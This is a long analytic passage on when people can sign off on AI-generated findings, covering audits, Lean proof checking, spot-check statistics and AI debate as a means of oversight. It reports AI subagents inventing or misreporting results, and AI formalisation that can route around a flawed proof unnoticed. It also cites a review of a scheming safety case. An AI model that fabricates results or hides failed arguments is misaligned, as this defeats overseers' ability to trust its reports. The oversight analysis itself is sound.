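Suppose the auditors find no faults in the toxicology system's work. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, explain why that could be a reason to believe the finding. They write about computer simulations. If scientists had to check every step of one, they could hardly ever justifiably believe the result. On Durán and Formanek's view, computational reliabilism, scientists are justified in believing the result if the simulation is a reliable process. Nobody can establish this by following the computation, so the evidence has to come from outside it. They give four sources:

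1. verification and validation, meaning tests of whether the program computes what it should and whether its results match the world;
2. robustness analysis, which examines whether the results survive changes to the model;
3. the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
4. expert knowledge.

Durán later applied the view to algorithms generally. According to *Beyond transparency* (2025), a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. Evidence of reliability comes from "reliability indicators", which *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) sorts into three groups: the quality of the algorithm's design and maintenance, its use of established science and expert assessment, and how communities came to accept it.

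The last group seems the weakest. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, observes that scientists who use AI-based measuring instruments often can't see the training data and don't know how the instruments fail. They rely instead on an institution's reputation, earlier use or reported performance. If laboratories adopt the toxicology system mainly because other laboratories have, the panel can learn very little from its popularity.

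Durán's definition also requires too little of signatories. Under it, the toxicologists could be justified in believing the finding simply because the system is reliable, even if they had no idea that it was. But to answer for the finding, they need to know what the indicators are and that somebody competent has checked them.

A doctor could accept all this and still object that she is prescribing this particular compound, not an average one. If a process is right 95% of the time, that rate doesn't show whether this finding is among the 5% it gets wrong. The reference-class problem also arises again here.

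A reliabilist can reply that the doctor already acts on evidence of this kind. A blood test is also reliable only in general, and she is not unreasonable to treat a patient based on one. That seems right, but auditors can also examine this particular case. They can check that the compound resembles those on which the developers tested the system, that nobody entered a measurement wrongly, and that the answer stays the same when they run the system again. Each check rules out one way this case could differ from those in which the system proved reliable, but the auditors can't rule out differences that nobody has thought of.

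### A clean process and a bad result

Auditors can find an honest, well-documented process behind a poor piece of research. Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

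The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results. Subagents, which handled parts of the work, misreported or invented results five times, but the main agent caught this every time. The code included a single script for reproducing all the results.

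The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In one project, the agent was supposed to design a detector for new data that differ from a model's training data. Several of its attempts failed, and it concluded that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this conclusion "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, found the experiments and methods "bizarre". Both agents had relied heavily on small datasets that were artificial or hand-picked.

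These papers could have passed most of an auditor's checks. The agents had disclosed their failures, and the papers were mostly about those failures. Checking the choice of data would have revealed the weakness, but only to an auditor who knew the field well enough to see that such data could not support the conclusions. That auditor would be assessing the first-order reasons for the findings as well as the process behind them, and the toxicologists cannot assess those reasons in their own case.

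Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and had their own preferred answers to the questions. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. But the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either, and the team got similar results when it repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol.

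### The PIP breast implants

A serious precedent for relying on a process audit comes from medicine. Under EU law at the time, a manufacturer of breast implants needed an independent certifier, called a notified body, to approve its design documents and quality system. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used the German company TÜV Rheinland, which visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. In March 2010, French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with unapproved industrial silicone. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, admitted that he had told staff to hide the evidence from TÜV Rheinland. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court convicted Mas of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison.

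Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman, had her implants removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that inspecting delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that PIP was not using the approved silicone. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also held that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim damages. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected Schmitt's claim.

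French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, and an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

TÜV Rheinland certified a quality system that might have produced acceptable implants if PIP had followed it. The inspectors relied heavily on what PIP chose to show them. Invoices would have been harder to falsify because the supplier had its own copies. Auditors of an AI system could compare the logs with the cloud provider's bills. If the developers had paid for far more computing time than the logged runs could have used, the auditors would have reason to ask about runs missing from the logs. *Schmitt* concerned what EU law required of notified bodies, but a panel can demand more before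 it signs.

PIP also chose and paid its own certifier, as manufacturers normally did. An auditor in that position has some reason not to look closely. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), which models how AI affects research and peer review, proposes outside funding for audits at research venues. It also proposes that venues reward reviewers for independently confirmed evidence, whether or not that evidence supports the AI system's recommendation.

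The EU tightened its rules in 2017. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years, and for high-risk devices they must test samples. Such testing would have been an effective check on PIP, since a laboratory can identify the silicone in an implant. The toxicologists have no comparably quick test for whether their compound is safe.

### What a clean audit entitles a signatory to say

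A clean audit entitles the panel to certify the procedure. The panel could write that independent auditors examined the data, code and logs, that the developers ran a named version of the system three times on this compound and got the same answer each time, and that the auditors found no leakage or undisclosed changes. It should write "found no" rather than "there were no", because auditors miss things. It should also say what the auditors couldn't see, such as training data that the developers kept secret.

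The panel needs other evidence to add that the compound is probably safe. If the system has a good record on similar compounds, a clean audit makes that record more relevant, because it gives the panel reason to think the developers produced this finding in the same way as the earlier ones. If there is no such record, the panel can say that the auditors found nothing wrong with how the developers obtained the answer, but it has little basis for estimating how likely the answer is to be correct. In that case, the certificate should state that the panel has not established that the compound is safe.

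## When can a machine-checked proof replace a human check?

The toxicologists' auditors can examine only how the system reached its answer, whereas mathematicians with a Lean proof can check the answer itself. The mathematicians still have to trust a few things, and a society that signs because of a Lean proof should know what those things are.

### What is left to trust

The first is the kernel, the part of Lean that accepts or rejects proofs. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logical language. Proof-writing tools and AI systems can make mistakes, but the kernel should reject any invalid step they produce. GPT-6 Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, and readers can accept the result without trusting Astra's reasoning because they rely on a fairly small program they can inspect instead of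 a very long argument.

They also have to accept the axioms. Anyone who writes a Lean proof can declare new axioms, so a cheat could declare the theorem itself as one and "prove" it in one line. Most mathematics in Lean uses only three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, and the second lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as equal. The third is a version of the axiom of choice, which allows picking an element from any non-empty collection. An author can also leave a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry", in which case Lean lists sorryAx as an additional axiom.

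Finally, the formal statement has to mean what people think it means, and the kernel can't check that.

### A trivial proof of the twin prime conjecture

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, as 11 and 13 do. Mathematicians have tried to prove it for more than a century. Someone might put it this way: for every number n, there are two different primes p and q, both greater than n, such that (p − q)² is at most 4. The square is there so that it doesn't matter which prime is larger. In Lean, this could become:

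`∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n < p ∧ n < q ∧ p ≠ q ∧ (p - q)^2 ≤ 4`

This looks right, but it has a very easy proof:

1. The symbol ℕ tells Lean that p and q are natural numbers, which can't be negative. When a subtraction of natural numbers would go below zero, Lean gives the answer 0. For example, 11 − 101 = 0.
2. For any n, choose two primes greater than n and call the smaller one p. Euclid showed that there are always more primes, so this is always possible.
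3. Then p − q = 0, and its square is 0, which is at most 4.

The kernel would accept this proof, and every step is valid, but the formal statement means only that there are infinitely many primes. Subtracting p and q as integers, so that the result can be negative, would restore the intended meaning.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a similar example. It defines a number as the smallest n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 always works. But Lean's function for finding the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 for an empty set, so Lean accepts proofs about a number that doesn't exist.

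### Checks before signing

A society can guard against most of these problems without reading the proof:

1. **List the axioms.** Lean has a command for this. uda-lab's *Leray–Hopf weak existence in Lean*, a project on the Navier–Stokes equations, reports that its four theorems use only the three standard axioms and no sorryAx. It also states what it does not claim, including that the solutions are unique.
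2. **Recheck the proof with an independent kernel.** Two kernels by different programmers are unlikely to contain the same bug, although an error in the logical rules themselves would affect both.
3. **Have experts read the statement and every definition it depends on.** They would need to know both the mathematics and Lean, since the twin prime mistake is invisible to someone who doesn't know how Lean subtracts.

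Software can help with the first two. On a Lean forum, Rute (2025) proposed an officially supported tool that would recheck proofs in a trusted kernel and track their axioms, because existing tools might rely on buggy components. Comparator, a tool on Reservoir, Lean's package index, now does much of this. The user puts the theorem in one file and the proposed proof in another, lists the permitted axioms, and can add a second kernel, nanoda. OpenAI's repository for the Navier–Stokes proof points to instructions for using Comparator, according to a copy of its notes on CodeKK.

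Keeping the theorem in a separate file is useful because a society can then write the statement itself. According to Lean's reference manual, one of the older checking tools can catch programs that bypass the kernel and add unchecked theorems. But its verdict is meaningful only if the people who wrote the imported libraries are not "very cunningly malicious". Such people could, for instance, change how Lean interprets the statement.

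The third check can be quick even if the proof is enormous. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines, as Bastounis and colleagues note, but the theorem can be stated in one line using only school arithmetic. Yang–Mills theory is much harder to state, so that committee needed specialists to compare the formal statement with the official problem.

Leaving this comparison to other AI systems is risky. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. Jack McCarthy, whom Bastounis and colleagues quote, looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Lean had accepted the code, but people who knew the subject soon saw that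 its statements did not match the textbook's.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code

Even if the formal statement is right, Lean may have checked a different proof from the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues, a Cambridge-led team, compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and described two differences. In one, a lemma needs m + 4 derivatives in the paper but m + 5 in the code.

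The other is in the part of the proof which shows that two solutions of the same problem must have the same velocity. This part presumably matters because the official problem requires that no smooth solution with finite energy exists for all time, and showing that one solution breaks down doesn't rule out another. At one step, the proof needs an upper limit on a quantity involving pressure. The paper and the code give different limits:

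| | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Paper | (C/R) × [(B + 1)√B + B^(3/4)/R^(3/4)] |
| Lean code | C × [(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + B^(3/4)/R^(7/4)] |

Here R is the size of the region, C is a constant, B measures the size of the difference between the two velocities, and A measures how sharply that difference varies. The last terms match once C/R is multiplied out, but the first terms don't, and A appears only in the Lean version. The arguments also differ. The paper cites an earlier work for a fact about an operation called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operation and makes up for it with a second inequality, which introduces A.

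Bastounis and colleagues explain how an AI system can formalise a theorem without revealing an error in the paper's proof. The system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks whether the code proves the theorem, but nothing checks whether the code follows the paper. If the paper contains an error, the system has an incentive to find a different argument, and readers may never learn that the original one failed.

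The team does not say whether the written proof is correct. Hindustan Times called the discrepancy unlikely to be fatal and reported that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is quite possible, but it would still mean that Lean checked only one of them.

Two differences in a 166-page paper are also weak evidence that the paper is wrong, because people often rearrange an argument to make it easier to formalise, as they did with the proof of the Kepler conjecture. The team thinks there may be more differences, and found the manual comparison delicate and very time-consuming. They also asked GPT-6 Astra about the pressure limit, and it agreed that the two versions differed, but they had told it what they were worried about, so their own comparison of the formulas is much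 better evidence.

They also make a stronger theoretical claim, that faithful translation by AI is "harder than any computational problem". They argue that a mathematical text may assume that some number exists, and whether it exists can depend on whether an equation has solutions in natural numbers. No program can decide this for every equation. But for a society to sign one theorem, experts only need to establish that this particular statement is faithful, and they can decline to sign if they can't tell.

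### What a society could sign

If a mathematical society had made these checks on the Navier–Stokes proof, it could write:

> The Lean code in version f9e8bc5 of OpenAI's repository proves the attached formal statement from Lean's three standard axioms. Two independent kernels accepted the proof. Three specialists, named below, have read the definitions and agree that the formal statement expresses statement C of the official problem.

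This would amount to vouching for the theorem, and the society could defend doing so without understanding the proof. The society would have run the kernels and chosen the specialists itself, so it would not be taking OpenAI's word for anything.

The specialists could also settle some doubts that running Lean cannot. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether a fluid with a force acting on it meets the official formulation. It does, and the specialists could confirm this by comparing the statement that was proved with the official one.

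On this basis the society could not say that the paper is correct. Gregory Eyink of Johns Hopkins University told Science News in September that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side". A society that wanted to vouch for the paper would need somebody to check the whole proof by hand, or to carefully compare each step with the Lean code.

The Lean proof also could not show that the result is important or that its ideas are original. A Lean proof of a dull theorem is just as valid, so the European Mathematical Society relied on its own knowledge of the field when it vouched for the importance of the announcement. Originality depends partly on what the model learned in training, which nobody outside OpenAI can inspect. At the Royal Society in October, Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, complained that the AI labs were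 doing only one part of the job.

### Outside mathematics

A program can check a theorem because it has all the axioms and definitions the theorem follows from, but whether a compound is safe depends on what it does to people. In toxicology, the nearest equivalent to a Lean check is an experiment or a prediction that comes true. Either can support a finding from an opaque system, because the result doesn't depend on who or what suggested the test.

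A successful laboratory test usually supports a finding much less strongly than a machine-checked proof does. Suppose the system predicts that a large dose of a compound will not damage rats' livers, and a laboratory test finds no damage. If 95% of safe compounds pass the test, but so do 30% of unsafe ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2. For a compound that was initially as likely to be safe as not, the probability of safety rises to 76%. If a theorem has been stated correctly in Lean, it could be false and still pass the check only if something were wrong with the kernel, the axioms or the computer, so the likelihood ratio is very large.

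They differ partly because a proof covers every case at once, while a laboratory tests some animals for a limited time. The toxicologists want to know about people who are older, sicker or taking other drugs. They also have to assume that the sample was pure, the equipment worked and rats resemble people in the relevant ways. A mathematician who suspects that the formal statement differs from the intended one can resolve this by reading the definitions. The toxicologists need more experiments to learn how far results in rats apply to people, and some uncertainty will remain.

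Narrow claims are easier to verify by experiment. If an AI system predicts that a molecule binds to a certain protein, a good experiment can nearly settle the question, because one clear case of binding is enough. Safety is much harder to establish, because it concerns harm that has not happened to anyone yet.

Anyone who runs the same Lean file with the same software should get the same verdict, but a second laboratory repeating an experiment uses different animals and may get a different result. Woit points out in *A Modest Proposal* that experimental scientists must describe their set-up precisely so that others can repeat the work, while mathematicians have traditionally relied on being able to check the proof. He thinks mathematicians who use AI agents should now describe their set-up too, partly to settle disputes about priority and partly so that others can learn the methods.

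A formal proof can't replace an experiment when the question is about the world. Hindustan Times reported that many physicists cared little whether anyone could prove that Yang–Mills theory exists, because its predictions already matched their data. The toxicologists could use Lean to prove that the compound never exceeds a certain level in a given mathematical model of the liver. Even a flawless proof could be no help to a patient whose liver doesn't behave like the model.

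## How much do partial spot checks buy?

Nobody can test a compound on every future patient, and few societies could find reviewers for hundreds of AI-written proofs. A signatory can still spot-check some findings in a batch or some parts of one finding. Anyone can roughly calculate the value of spot-checking a batch. The value of checking part of a finding depends mostly on whether an error elsewhere in the finding would show up in that part.

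### Sixty results out of 372

Suppose a mathematical society wants to vouch for the main results of the 372 families that OpenAI released in October, counting one result per family. It draws 60 at random, and experts who check them completely find no errors. For a large batch, the society can calculate what this shows as follows:

1. If a proportion p of the findings are false, the chance that one random check finds nothing wrong is 1 − p.
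2. The chance that n checks all find nothing wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. The society looks for the value of p that makes this chance 5%. With any higher error rate, fewer than one sample in twenty would come out clean.
4. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n random checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 60 checks, that limit is 5%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators require it for estimating how common a side effect might be when no patient in the trials had it.

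For a batch of only 372 results, the society can calculate the chance of missing every false one more exactly. If k results are false, the chance that all of them are among the 312 it did not draw is 312/372 × 311/371 × 310/370 and so on, with k factors.

| False results in the batch | Chance that 60 random checks miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 16 | 5.6% |
| 17 | 4.7% |

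So a clean sample is compatible with up to 16 false results at the 5% level. If there were only one false result, the society would have had a 16% chance of catching it. To raise that chance to 95%, it would have to check 354 of the 372 results.

Whether 60 checks are enough therefore depends on how people will use the batch. A limit of 16 false results is quite informative if they want to know whether OpenAI's model mostly produces correct theorems. It is less useful to somebody who builds five years of work on one unchecked theorem, because that theorem could still be false.

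The calculation also assumes that the experts never miss an error. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the experts noticed only 70% of the false results they examined, the 5% limit would rise to about 7%.

If they find one false result among the 60, the limit rises to about 8%, and the best estimate is that the whole batch contains about six false results. OpenAI could correct the one they found, but the sample still wouldn't count as clean, because the other five or so would remain uncorrected.

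As with a track record, a smaller group gives a much weaker limit. If only ten of the 60 were in mathematical logic, the society could say only that the error rate in logic is below about 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, but it is a poor approximation for fewer than about 30 checks.)

### Checking what one can check

These figures hold only for a random sample, but reviewers understandably choose papers in their own field or ones short enough to read in a week. Suppose they can follow 200 of the 372 results, and all 40 false ones are among the other 172. If they draw their 60 from the 200, they will find no errors, however often they repeat the check. The rule of three would then put the error rate below 5%, when it is 11% across all 372. A random sample of 60 from the whole batch would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing all 40.

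OpenAI's Lean proofs, which covered roughly 156 of the 372 results, are an extreme case of a non-random sample. If those 156 had been a random sample with no errors, they would be compatible with at most five false results in the whole batch. But a false theorem has no correct proof to formalise, so any false results must be among those without Lean proofs, unless a formal statement is wrong. The 156 successes therefore give almost no information about the error rate in the rest. Andrew Sutherland seems to have had this in mind. He expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he was worried about the proofs Lean had not checked.

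A society can protect itself by drawing the sample after the developer has fixed the batch, and by not replacing hard results with easier ones. If it draws 60 and its experts can't follow 12 of them, it should report 48 checked and 12 unresolved. The unresolved 12 suggest that the experts can't follow about a fifth of the batch.

The society should also draw single results, not whole families. One sign error caused all three of OpenAI's first withdrawals, so related manuscripts may well share errors. Each family contains about two manuscripts. If the society drew 30 families and read all 60 or so manuscripts, it might learn little more than it would from 30 independent checks, and the upper limit on the error rate would be nearer 10% than 5%.

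### Looking where the risk is

Random samples can be wasteful, because a routine lemma is as likely to be checked as a claim about the Riemann hypothesis. Financial auditors often examine every very large or suspicious transaction and take a random sample of the rest. They may also draw invoices with a probability proportional to their value, so that one for £1 million is a thousand times as likely to be drawn as one for £1,000. If 60 such draws are clean, the rule of three limits false invoices to about 5% of the total value, rather than 5% of the number of invoices. A panel of toxicologists could likewise weight findings by how many patients would take each compound.

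Suppose the mathematical society checks the 30 results it considers riskiest and uses its other 30 checks on a random sample of the remaining 342. If the batch contains six false results and four of them are among the risky 30, the society will find those four. With 60 purely random checks, it would find about one on average.

But it learns less about the rest. Sixty clean checks are still compatible with up to 31 false results among the other 342. If the society is wrong about where the risk lies, only the 30 random checks protect it. So it should keep some random checks however confident it is about the risks, and base its stated limit only on those.

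Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, show that following suspicions most of the time can require many more checks than choosing at random. In their example, an AI system proposes a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two places at once. An organiser checks one requirement at a time and carries out each check correctly with 90% probability. She wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a schedule that breaks one requirement. If she always picks a requirement at random, she needs 332 checks that find no violation. If she picks at random only a fifth of the time and otherwise follows her suspicions, she needs 1,663, because the guarantee doesn't rely on her suspicions, which might be mistaken. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker.

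### One bad step

The schedule is a single claim with 100 parts, and one conflict makes it false. Long arguments are usually like this too. Suppose a proof has 5,000 steps and one is wrong. A referee who checks 500 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it, and one who checks 4,500 still has a 10% chance of missing it. After 500 clean checks, up to 28 bad steps remain compatible with the result. That would be a very good error rate for 5,000 separate theorems, but a single bad step in a proof may leave the conclusion unsupported.

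The toxicologists face the same difficulty if they test the compound only on liver cells, because even an excellent liver test will not reveal damage to the heart.

Some claims have a structure that prevents errors from going undetected in the unchecked part, and matrix multiplication is the standard example. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Each entry in the product of two square matrices A and B is found by multiplying the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and adding the results. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose an AI system reports that the product is C. If only one of C's million entries is wrong, recalculating one entry at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding the error.

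Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much better test in the 1970s:

1. Pick a random list of zeros and ones, r, with one number for each column.
2. Multiply B by r, and then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. If the two answers differ, C is wrong. If they agree, repeat the test with a new random list.

For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system's answer, C, has (43, 51) as its second row. With r = (0, 1), Br is (6, 8) and A(Br) is (22, 50), but Cr is (22, 51), so the test catches the error. With r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr are both (19, 43), so the test misses it.

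A single trial misses a wrong product with probability at most one half, however large the matrices are. Suppose the entry of C in row i and column j is off by d. With the other numbers in r fixed, changing the number in position j from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two answers in row i by d. The difference therefore can't be zero in both cases, so at least one of the two equally likely choices exposes the error.

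The trials are independent, so twenty of them miss a wrong product with probability at most (1/2)²⁰, which is 1 in 1,048,576. Each trial takes at most three million multiplications, so all twenty take at most 60 million instead of a billion. The test works because multiplying by r combines every entry in a row into one total, which a single wrong entry can change.

This guarantee doesn't depend on the system's track record or on how it found C. It holds even if the system is trying to deceive the checker, as long as the system has to commit to C before it sees the random lists. A signatory who has run twenty trials can assert outright that the product is correct.

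People make mistakes when they carry out such tests. Zhang and colleagues compare a person multiplying two 20 × 20 matrices directly with the same person running five of Freivalds's trials. With the error rates they assume, the person could accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time by the direct method, but at most 3.3% of the time with the trials. The trials also give a correct product more chances to fail by accident, so the guaranteed chance of accepting one falls from 94% to 91%. They have not yet tested these figures on people.

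### Interactive proofs

Freivalds's checker does less work than the system that multiplied the matrices. Computer scientists extended this idea in the 1980s with interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover. An honest prover should be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and no prover should have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

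In a familiar illustration, a seller tells a colour-blind inspector that two balls are different colours. The inspector holds the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. The seller then has to say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be less than one in a million. If she is right all twenty times, the inspector has good evidence that the colours differ, even though he still can't see the difference.

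Computer scientists later showed that questioning of this kind can check a vast range of mathematical claims. One common method turns the claim into a statement about polynomials, which are expressions such as x³ + 2x. Just as two different straight lines cross at most once, two different polynomials of degree 100 agree for at most 100 values of x. So even if the claim contains only a small lie, the prover's wrong polynomial will differ from the right one at almost every value the verifier could choose. If the verifier compares the two at one value chosen at random from a million, the chance that they agree is at most one in 10,000.

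The PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, shows that any formal proof can be rewritten, at greater length, so that a checker who reads only a few randomly chosen symbols has at least an even chance of rejecting a supposed proof of a false theorem. This works because the rewriting spreads any error through the text. The referee with the 5,000-step proof doesn't have those odds, because each error in an ordinary proof stays in one place.

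Most scientific findings are not stated precisely enough for these methods, which work only if a known proportion of the possible questions would expose a false claim. No one knows how to turn "the compound is safe" into a claim like that. The AI system could answer every question about the compound consistently and still be wrong about its effects in the body. Zhang and colleagues point out that a verifier can check that a system has quoted a source correctly without learning whether the source is right.

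The toxicologists could instead test the compound on volunteers. But it may harm only a few people, just as a proof may have an error in only one step. If the compound injures one patient in 10,000, a trial of 300 people has a 97% chance of finding no injuries. If the trial found none, the panel could say only that the risk is below about 1%, by the rule of three.

### Letting two systems argue

When no exact test exists, a second AI system might still point to the part that needs checking. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides between them. If one system defends a 5,000-step argument and its opponent finds the bad step, the judge needs to examine only that step. The proposal relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute, which is an empirical question.

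Early experiments had mixed results. Ought (2020), a research organisation, divided short arguments about film reviews into steps and showed each participant only one step. Checking step by step caught some of the invalid arguments, while judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. But people disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdicts were unreliable. In 2023 and 2024, several teams found that debate helped judges when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see, but did not consistently help otherwise.

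Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", where a single system argues for an answer that is correct half the time. The toxicologists are in a similar position if they question only the system that produced the finding. Consultancy may also become more dangerous as systems improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier study in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate.

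Two more recent experiments tested debate on people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited judges with mainstream or sceptical views about Covid-19 and asked them whether factual claims about it were true. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used ten scientific and technological topics that few people know about, such as mirror life. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The experiments involved 507 human judgements, and the researchers also tried AI models as judges.

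| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People with mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Carro and colleagues | People without expertise | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

In both experiments, people did better with debate than with a single adviser. But 57.6% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the judges in that group had started below 50%, so some of their improvement may have been chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Individuals who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, so they were badly overconfident. Even 75% accuracy is too low to justify signing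 off on a drug.

Results for AI judges were less consistent. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after debate, but not by a statistically significant amount. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell. Judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's verdict, and did so more often when their own was right.

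*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may explain some of this variation. In the study, AI judges assessed answers to programming problems and logic puzzles with known solutions. One stronger model proposed an answer, and another could agree or disagree with it. Debate beat consultancy for three of the five pairs of models, mainly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three pairs, the critic was clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge summarised its objections instead of testing them. This pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added almost nothing.

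Weaker judges may do better if the systems cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreements step by step. This improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3% on average compared with debate, but stronger judges did slightly worse.

Questioning also works less well on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 66.9% of the correct initial answers unchanged and 14.9% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. On the more difficult Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25.0% of the correct answers and 32.1% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 0.8, so its acceptance was no evidence that an answer was right.

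The toxicologists could still ask a system that had proved better than them at spotting false claims of safety to critique their finding. It might point them to an old study in which a similar compound damaged rats' kidneys, and they could read the study and repeat the test. That would be much better than checking a random part of the finding. But if the critic found nothing, they would have no limit on the chance that it had missed an error, like the one half in Freivalds's check, because nobody knows how often such a critic misses a dangerous compound that toxicologists can't recognise themselves.

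## How do the three grounds compare, and what do they add up to?

Besides a critic's verdict, the toxicologists may have a track record, an audit and a liver test. None of these would usually justify a signature by itself. How far they justify one together depends largely on whether they miss the same errors.

| | Track record | Process audit | Spot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of | How often the system was right about similar findings | Whether the developers produced the finding as they say they did | Whether the checked parts are true, or, for a random sample, how many findings in the batch are false |
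| Errors it misses | Anything peculiar to this finding or to a new kind of finding | Wrong conclusions from honest work; anything outside the logs | Errors in the unchecked parts |
| Cost | Little if the outcomes are known, otherwise years of tests | Weeks or months of specialists' time | Minutes for a matrix product, years for an animal study |
| Access to the developer | All past findings, including failures, with dates and model versions | The most: data, code, logs and the model itself | Often none beyond a full statement of the finding |
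| How a developer could game it | Choose easy questions, leave out failures, or change the model afterwards | Run attempts off the record, or hire a lenient auditor | Steer the checkers towards the strong parts, or prepare for a predictable test |

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives some idea of how much work outside review takes. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on one published argument, in which Google DeepMind claimed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers had little contact with the company, so they spent some of that time reconstructing things it had not published, such as the ways the model could cause harm. Auditors who also had to read logs and rerun code would presumably need longer.

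A random spot check is the hardest of the three to game, if the developer commits to its findings before anyone draws the sample. Developers have more control over track records and audits because they supply most of the material. But a spot check becomes easier to game if it always uses the same test. If the panel tests every compound on the same liver cells, a developer can tune its system to that test, and the remaining false findings will tend to be the ones the test misses.

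### Adding up the evidence

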